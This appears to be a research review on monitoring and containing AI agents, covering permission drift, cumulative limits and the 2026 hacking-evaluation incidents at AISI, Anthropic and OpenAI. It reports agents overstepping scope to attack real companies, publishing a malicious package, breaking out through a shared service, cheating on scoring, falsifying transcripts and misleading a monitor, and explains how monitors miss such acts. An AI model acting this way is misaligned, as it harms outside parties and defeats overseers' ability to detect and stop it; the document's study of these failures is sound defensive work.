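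In the earlier example, 8 of 10 harmful actions crossed the boundary, and the system caught 72% of all harmful actions. Suppose the operator adds ten exceptions, and each removes 5% of the remaining crossings from review, harmful and harmless alike. The share of harmful actions that cross falls from 80% to about 48%, overall recall falls from 72% to 43%, and the number of reviews falls from 700 to about 420. An operator who watches only the alarms would see fewer and might conclude that the agent had become safer.

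Auto mode partly reverses this widening by suspending the broad rules, but they stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves auto mode to check each command personally may find that many commands run without a prompt. Narrow rules can also accumulate, and those stay in force in auto mode.

### Limits on running totals

Even when the boundary and the agent's behaviour are stable, steps that look harmless can add up to harm within a single task. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log file with hidden instructions that make an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, so a check on each action allows every restart, even though together they keep the service down.

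Their system, also called RATION, limits totals as well as single actions. Before a task begins, a language model extracts any limits from the user's request, such as a permitted email recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or at most three emails in all. The model also assigns the task to a category, such as scheduling. The system uses earlier harmless runs in that category to list the usual tools and to set thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). Each threshold is the 95th percentile of those runs.

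An ordinary program then checks every tool call without consulting a model. It blocks any call that breaks a limit from the request or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a behavioural threshold, the program holds it and asks the agent to reread the user's request. The agent can propose the call again if it still thinks the call is necessary. After each hold, the threshold rises to 1.5 times its previous value.

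This growth keeps interruptions rare on long tasks but makes monitoring less sensitive. Suppose the threshold for calls that change data starts at 8 and each intervention multiplies it by 1.5. Six interventions raise it to 12, 18, 27, about 40, about 61 and about 91, more than 11 times its starting value. If the threshold rose by 8 each time instead, the agent would face 11 interventions over its first 91 such calls. But with multiplication by 1.5, the agent can make about 30 of these calls between the sixth and seventh interventions, nearly four times the original limit.

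Whether that trade is good depends on how much harm each call can do. A few wide gaps are acceptable for edits under version control. For payments or deletions, the unchecked damage would grow with the total, so a constant step or a firm ceiling would be safer. The intervention is also weak because the agent judges its own call. Du and colleagues suggest asking the user when one is present. An operator could let the agent answer the first two or three interventions and require a separate reviewer after that.

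The thresholds will also interrupt legitimate work. If future tasks resemble past ones, about 5% of harmless runs should exceed each threshold, so between about 5% and 15% should exceed at least one of the three.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of prompt-injection attacks. They used GPT-5.4 for the DTap set and an older model, GPT-4.1, for the other three, so that enough attacks would succeed to measure a defence.

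| Test set | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Completed tasks without an attack, no defence | Completed tasks without an attack, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

The results are strong, and the loss of useful work is small. The largest drop, on AgentDyn, is within a margin of error of about 12 points. None of the 13 other defences in the comparison had both fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks under attack. But limits on single actions account for most of the improvement, as the researchers' test of adding one control at a time shows:

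| Controls in use | Successful attacks, DTap telecom tasks | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Single-action limits from the request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also limits on totals from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also behavioural thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The two kinds of cumulative limit account for about a third of the reduction on AgentDyn and 7% on the telecom tasks. These shares might have differed if the researchers had added the controls in another order. Moving the behavioural thresholds to the 80th percentile or to the highest value in earlier runs changed the attack rate by less than a percentage point, so their exact levels mattered little in these tests.

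Du and colleagues also tested how agents behave after a harmless error. In 12 tasks, the web page the user had named was missing, and unprotected agents often went on to probe other parts of the site. They did something unsafe in 83.3% of these runs, compared with 25% under the best rival defence and none under RATION. In 18 tasks where a website refused further requests, the rate fell from 11.1% to zero. Cumulative limits should suit such cases, because each retry looks reasonable and nobody intends harm.

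The samples are small, however, so even with no unsafe runs in 12, the true rate could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers did not report which of RATION's controls stopped the unsafe behaviour, so the list of usual tools may have helped.

RATION restarts its count with each task, so an agent that copied one customer's record to the wrong place in each of a thousand tasks might never exceed a threshold. It also counts a shell command as one call whether the command deletes one file or ten thousand. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their system has less to check when tools accept free-form commands, and coding agents rely heavily on such tools. An operator could instead count files deleted, money spent or data sent out, and keep the count running across tasks.

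The thresholds could also drift. If the operator recalculated them every month from recent runs, slow growth in the agent's activity would raise them, much as it raises a self-updating baseline.

### Limits that can only tighten

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) takes the opposite approach from using a threshold that grows. It argues that an agent can keep all its authorisations and still become unsafe, because an access system that checks requests one at a time has no memory of earlier ones. Such a system would allow a $4,800 transfer even if it were the fifth in a row to the same destination.

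They distinguish four causes of this decline. An agent's behaviour may drift, attackers may learn where the limits lie, settings may no longer suit current conditions, or a monitor may become steadily stricter towards groups on which it has little data. Their rule allows an action only when:

estimated capacity to act correctly ≥ estimated unobserved risk + safety margin

The unobserved risk is the sum of three estimates, for drift, for unequal treatment of groups, and for sequences that look worse together than apart. To estimate drift, the system compares recent behaviour with a reference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each type of action, p is its recent share and q its share in the reference:

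divergence = sum over action types of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Suppose 90% of an agent's actions are reads and 10% are writes, and the share of writes rises by 2 percentage points a month. After ten months the mix is 70% reads and 30% writes, and its divergence from the original is 0.154. If the operator replaced the reference every month, no monthly divergence would exceed 0.0022. The choice of reference matters as much here as it does for a simple count.

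When risk rises, this controller may tighten the agent's limits or stop the agent, but it may not loosen the limits. This prevents an attacker, or a run of lucky results, from gradually relaxing them. It also means that the agent can stay restricted after a temporary scare until a person intervenes. The fourth cause of decline, the monitor that grows ever stricter, is a loop in which blocks produce more apparent anomalies, which then justify more blocks. A controller that can only tighten can escape that loop only by stopping the agent. Marín and Chaudhary prove that their controller always has a permissible option, but stopping the agent counts as one, so the proof does not show that the agent can keep doing useful work.

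The paper offers a framework and software but no quantitative test of either. Its most specific claim is that, without adaptive monitoring, a drifting agent breaks at least one limit within a few hundred operations of the first sign of trouble. This claim rests on eleven case studies and a simulation of 847 workflows by another researcher, Rath, in which drift began after a median of 73 interactions. The simulation found a 42% fall in task success, which measures lost usefulness, not harm. The argument that authorisation alone cannot detect drift is sound, but the timescale remains a hypothesis.

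### Choosing a remedy

The four main remedies address different forms of drift, so an operator who uses only one will leave gaps.

| Remedy | What it limits or reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring permissions | Exceptions that widen the envelope | Renewal can become automatic |
| Cumulative limits | Small steps that add up | Each reset erases the history |
| Fixed reference | Slow changes in behaviour, including those a self-updating baseline would absorb | More false alarms when legitimate work changes |
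| Periodic review | All four forms, if the reviewer has the full history | Slow, and dependent on people's attention |

Expiring permissions limit the build-up of allow rules. A developer who adds one exception a week will have 52 in force after a year if none expires, but only about four if each lasts 30 days. However, people must keep renewing the exceptions they still need, which can cause the same approval fatigue that led them to write broad rules. An operator can reduce this by letting unused exceptions lapse and showing how the agent used the others before asking anyone to renew them. A permission can also end with the task or the command, as Claude Code's network approvals now do.

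Cumulative limits are most useful where the operator can count the harm directly, as with money, deleted files or data sent out. A limit per task catches a single run that does too much harm, and a monthly limit for the whole account catches small amounts spread over many tasks. The monthly limit has to be higher to allow for legitimate work, so it takes longer to catch any one bad run.

For behaviour that has no natural ceiling, a fixed reference with a CUSUM test is a better choice. The operator can also keep a self-updating baseline to detect sudden changes. If only the fixed reference raises an alarm, the change was probably slow, and the investigator should look at months of records instead of the latest run. None of these remedies is sufficient against deliberate evasion, because anyone who knows the limits and references can try to keep harmful behaviour below them.

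Periodic review is the only one of the four remedies that lets someone judge whether a change was legitimate. A reviewer can compare the current list of exceptions with the original, ask what each exception is for, and use random audits to see what the agent does under them. But a review that compares each quarter only with the previous one acts as a slow self-updating baseline. If every quarterly review accepts a 15% increase in the agent's activity, the activity triples in two years (1.15⁸ ≈ 3.1) without anyone approving a tripling. The reviewer therefore needs to see the total change since the operator first set the limits, as well as the change since the last review.

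## What the incidents of 2026 show

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents in their tests had acted against real people or companies. The agents were doing hacking exercises, which developers use to test how dangerous a model could be. They ran without some of the safeguards in released products, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had its automated reviewer switched on. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how well those reviewers work, but they show how boundaries and alarms performed when agents worked for hours and could do real damage.

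| Incident | Envelope | Did agents break through a technical limit? | What raised the alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | A practice network and the open internet | No | General network monitoring | Up to 3 days |
| Anthropic, three incidents from April on | A practice network, supposedly without internet access | No, the internet was open by mistake | A search of old records | About 3 months for the earliest |
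| Anthropic, January | The same | No | A later look at old records | About 7 months |
| OpenAI, May to July | Isolated computers and a shared software service | Yes | A security alert, after earlier warnings | 8 days after the break-in at another company began |

### Harm that crossed no technical boundary

AISI was comparing two practice networks in 122 runs with seven models, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, which occurred in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

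No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and none of the 19 harmful actions crossed its edge, so s was zero for a trigger placed there.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff started reading the agent's record within minutes of the alert and stopped every run within an hour, so nearly all the delay was in detection. The monitoring could detect unusual traffic but could not tell whether an agent was keeping to its exercise, and staff found the full set of 19 actions only by going through the records afterwards.

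Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are not reliable rates for either model because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and concedes that it was too slow to revisit that decision. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its scope, but agents overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is now adding the detailed network controls that its other evaluations already had, and monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action during a run.

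### A boundary that was never there

Anthropic's agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts also set no limits on where to look for the text. The boundary was therefore only a false description of the environment, not enforced by any instruction or technical block.

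The four incidents involved seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public Python package registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another outside system after accidentally making its own target unreachable.

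Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of this at the time, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed either. The registry's security system removed the malicious package within an hour, but that did not alert Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not give the sampling rate. If reviewers had read a random 2% of transcripts, for example, they would have had about a 13% chance of seeing at least one of the seven runs (1 − 0.98⁷), and they would still have had to recognise the harm.

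The January agent realised that its exercise had become impossible and tried to abort, but another configuration error made the command fail. It tried to quit seven more times. These attempts were a warning, but nobody was set up to receive it. A trigger on repeated attempts to quit could have brought in a person without having to judge whether a particular action was harmful.

### Searching 481 million records

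Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own. It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents by the next day. The search left out some transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic found the January incident among them in August, while gathering records for an outside investigation. A better reviewer would not have caught it in the original search, because those transcripts were not included.

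The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. According to Anthropic, a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged, or 1.9% of the total.

This applies the design of a boundary with a trigger to old records. At a hypothetical 10 cents per review, the second stage would cost $920,000, compared with $48 million for having Claude read everything. The saving depends on the first scan, because Claude reviewed only transcripts in which the scan found a sign of internet access. Harm to an internal system might have left no such sign.

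The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four is consistent with a recall as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so they were an easier test than unknown ones would have been.

### Replaying the incidents through monitors

Anthropic later ran its monitors on the records of three incidents to see what they would have caught. The monitors included auto mode's reviewer and an offline monitor, which reads records afterwards and is mainly meant to detect sabotage.

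| Agent | Actions auto mode would have denied | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions flagged with the agent's reasoning, about 50% without it |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Incident flagged, probably only because the agent wrote about the harm it had caused |

The denial rates do not measure recall. Much of what the agents did was hacking that the exercise called for, so a reviewer that denied all hacking would have a high denial rate without detecting when an agent had moved to a real target. Anthropic does not use auto mode in these evaluations because it would block too much.

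Auto mode turns to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total, so a reviewer can stop a run without denying every harmful action. If denials were independent, three in a row would come after an average of about 7 actions at Mythos 5's denial rate, 11 at Opus 4.7's and 3,100 at the internal model's 7%. The internal model would reach 20 total denials first, after about 290 actions. It began attacking systems near its target around action 764, so even a 7% denial rate might have brought in a person in time. But if most of the denials came late in the run, the user would have been alerted too late.

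Anthropic suggests that the internal model's rate was so low because its run looked like an ordinary exercise, and the reviewer's instructions in auto mode are not to block intended exercise activity. An exemption for legitimate hacking is hard to limit to the right targets if the reviewer does not know what they are.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block hacking in released models, would have stopped all three incidents. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described an attack, so they would have prevented the tests as well as the harm. When Anthropic scored only the agents' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each record.

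### How an agent's reasoning misled the monitor

The two results for Mythos 5 come from the same monitor reviewing the same actions, with and without the agent's reasoning. In that reasoning, the agent had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and a monitor that accepted this had no reason to flag an attack on simulated targets. When the monitor saw only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50 times as many actions.

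The evidence did not support the agent's account. Anthropic showed each result from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the agent had recognised about 1% as signs of the real internet. It was already carrying out a plan to finish its task, and Anthropic describes its reasoning as biased towards continuing. The agent may not have been lying, but the monitor accepted its mistaken account either way. Auto mode's reviewer never sees the agent's messages, so it cannot be misled in this way.

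Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor can make the monitor worse. With the internal research model, the offline monitor flagged nothing in the instructions, tool calls or results, and reacted only when the agent wrote in its reasoning that its target was real. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and escalate if either run raised an alarm. That would probably have been enough for these three incidents, though it would double the cost of monitoring and add false alarms.

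### Monitors that end the run

In August, Anthropic introduced a monitor that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Auto mode, by contrast, denies the action and lets the agent try something else.

Anthropic's reruns of the incidents support the stricter response. After a denial, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic also reran the model from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

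| Turns between the reminder and the decision | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A warning that works when the agent reads it can therefore lose more than half its effect within three turns. A limit stated only in the opening prompt of a 30-hour run may have very little effect by the end.

The wording of a warning also matters. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company it was attacking was real, and more evidence of this hardly changed its behaviour. In reruns, it acted against the company 69% of the time without a warning, 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and never when the operator told it this directly. A reviewer that denies an action should probably explain that the agent lacks permission, not only that the action is dangerous.

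Anthropic reports that the new monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents, but it gives no rates, and it built the monitors after seeing that behaviour. A false alarm is more disruptive than in auto mode, because it ends a run that may already have lasted a day. For training, Anthropic modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to learn to evade it.

The company now asks outside testers to run similar monitoring, verify the sandbox before each evaluation, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

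### Alarms that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's agents did break through a technical boundary. Each worked on an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet or to other agents. They could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted, and that service could reach the internet.

In May, during training, agents started using the service to leave each other messages. OpenAI had given them the credentials, so they didn't need a security flaw to do this. Agents later exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July, during a hacking evaluation, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes several warnings it had before the break-in in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

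| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not know its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package service under heavy use | Staff rebuilt the service and revoked credentials, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
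| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The June alert came 14 days before the break-in, and the early July alert came 6 days before it. In both cases the trigger worked and people investigated. In July they found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package service. They treated this as a fault to repair, and the agents then found another way through the rebuilt service.

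Hugging Face reacted sooner than OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company shut the intruders out after two days and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing where it came from. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible about a week after the breach.

Difficult tasks played a large part in the incidents. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Faulty or impossible tasks also featured in the incidents at AISI and Anthropic. An operator could therefore watch an agent more closely once it has failed at the same task for a long time, even if it has not yet tried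 to cross a boundary.

### What the agents did to their own records

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat on it.

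Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that paused for this reason. Another agent then posted a message with a six-minute deadline, telling it to go ahead. A reviewer that compared each action with the user's request could have identified the problem, but one that treated messages from other agents as instructions could have made the same mistake as the agents that received them.

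The agents also tried to hide evidence of cheating. METR found that they had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors read. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside its remit, so the difference remains unresolved. Either way, a monitor should read a log that the agent cannot alter.

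METR's account has other limits. It mostly covers one week, 7 to 13 July, and leaves out both the earlier training incidents and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

### OpenAI's replays and its new stopping rule

OpenAI ran Auto-review, its automated reviewer, on some of the incident's records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The result is preliminary and includes no exact rate. It also does not show how many of those actions Auto-review would have checked in normal use, because the reviewer checks only actions that need extra permission. The agents' first messages went through a service they already had permission to use.

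OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents often discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, so replaying the incident does not test them on an unfamiliar case. An earlier alert alone would also not have been enough, given how staff responded to the alerts they received.

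The more important change may be the rule for responding to an alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it, but staff would now be expected to pause a run even if they were only unsure. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

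This rule makes false alarms disruptive. Suppose a monitor raises ten alarms a week, one of them real, and staff can dismiss six of the false ones in time. The other three would each pause an evaluation needlessly. Those pauses would do far less harm than a break-in at another company, but staff who see many of them may start dismissing alarms too quickly. Anthropic had this problem with its training environments, where human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives.

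### Attempts to leave a simulated sandbox

Anthropic built simulations to measure how often its models would behave in similar ways. One set gave the models ordinary work in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems, but they could not complete any of the tasks without probing or breaking the sandbox. Another was a faulty hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope.

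| Model | Attempted to cross the sandbox boundary | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but its chart shows a higher figure for Sonnet 4.6. Newer models generally made fewer attempts. An operator who changes models could therefore see the number of crossings rise or fall sharply even if the work stayed the same, and would have to measure the trigger's workload again.

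Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in one test, but in a separate hacking test, where it could reach outside targets over a simulated internet, it did something severely harmful in a third of the runs. The two tests differ in many ways, but monitoring triggered only by sandbox escapes could make this model look safer than it is.

The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Anthropic's automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour in the hacking exercise. The exercise was also a simulation, and the models took severely harmful actions in it only when they treated some part of the situation as fake. A third simulation imitated the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks did in 38% of runs.

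### Stronger containment or better detection

The incidents at Anthropic and AISI make the strongest case for putting containment first. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, and a list of permitted destinations could have kept AISI's agents away from strangers. Neither measure requires anyone to recognise harm. But restricting internet access makes a test less realistic, and AISI had allowed access partly to imitate what a capable human attacker could use.

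However, OpenAI's agents were already in sandboxes. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green criticises OpenAI for doing nothing when a team saw the message board in May, and for acting only after the package service crashed. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared service. Agents in ordinary use could do the same through email, office chat and shared documents. Many agents would be useless without these channels, so somebody has to monitor what passes through them.

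*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), written for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, puts more weight on detection. It argues that AI developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. Developers cannot contain a loss of control they have not detected. Anthropic did not find the January incident for seven months, which fits this argument well.

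In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. Examples missing from the public version of the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it is authorised to do there. In its example, a gym's agent was limited in which booking service it could call, but not in whose reservation it could act on. AISI's agents likewise had permission to use the internet, but nobody had specified what they could do to the people they met on it. Neither a tighter sandbox nor a better alarm directly addresses this problem. A monitor also needs rules about what the agent may do, because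 without them it can only look for unusual behaviour.

OpenAI's experience does not clearly support either side. Its containment failed, but its detection alerted people twice in the two weeks before the break-in. It had no rule that an unexplained boundary crossing stops the run. Containment still has to come first for actions that nobody can undo, since even a fast alarm may come too late. An agent must be able to reach some things to do its work, and protecting those depends on detection and on a person or program with the authority to stop the agent.

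### How far a few unusual tests can be generalised

A single well-documented incident can prove that something is possible. Before July, a developer might have doubted that hundreds of agents in separate sandboxes would coordinate an attack without being told to. But the incidents don't show how often this happens. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, while Anthropic found seven runs with serious incidents among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. Neither rate applies to a coding agent at work, because AISI's runs combined open internet access, disabled safeguards and a hard hacking exercise, and most of Anthropic's transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone.

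Early explanations can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat reassured that the internal research model, its most recent, had stopped once it realised that its target was real. By September, after more thorough tests, the company concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When it reran the internal model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again in only about 5.5% of runs, which suggests that the original stop was mostly luck.

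Reruns like these are one way to learn more from a small number of cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists other questions that METR wants investigators to answer, including which safeguards were active, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

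Anthropic's sandbox simulations are more relevant to ordinary coding work than the incidents themselves, because the simulated tasks were not about hacking and most of the models still tried to cross the boundary. But none of the tasks could be completed within the rules. An agent whose network access fails halfway through a job faces a similar obstacle, and nobody has published how often that happens or what agents usually do next.
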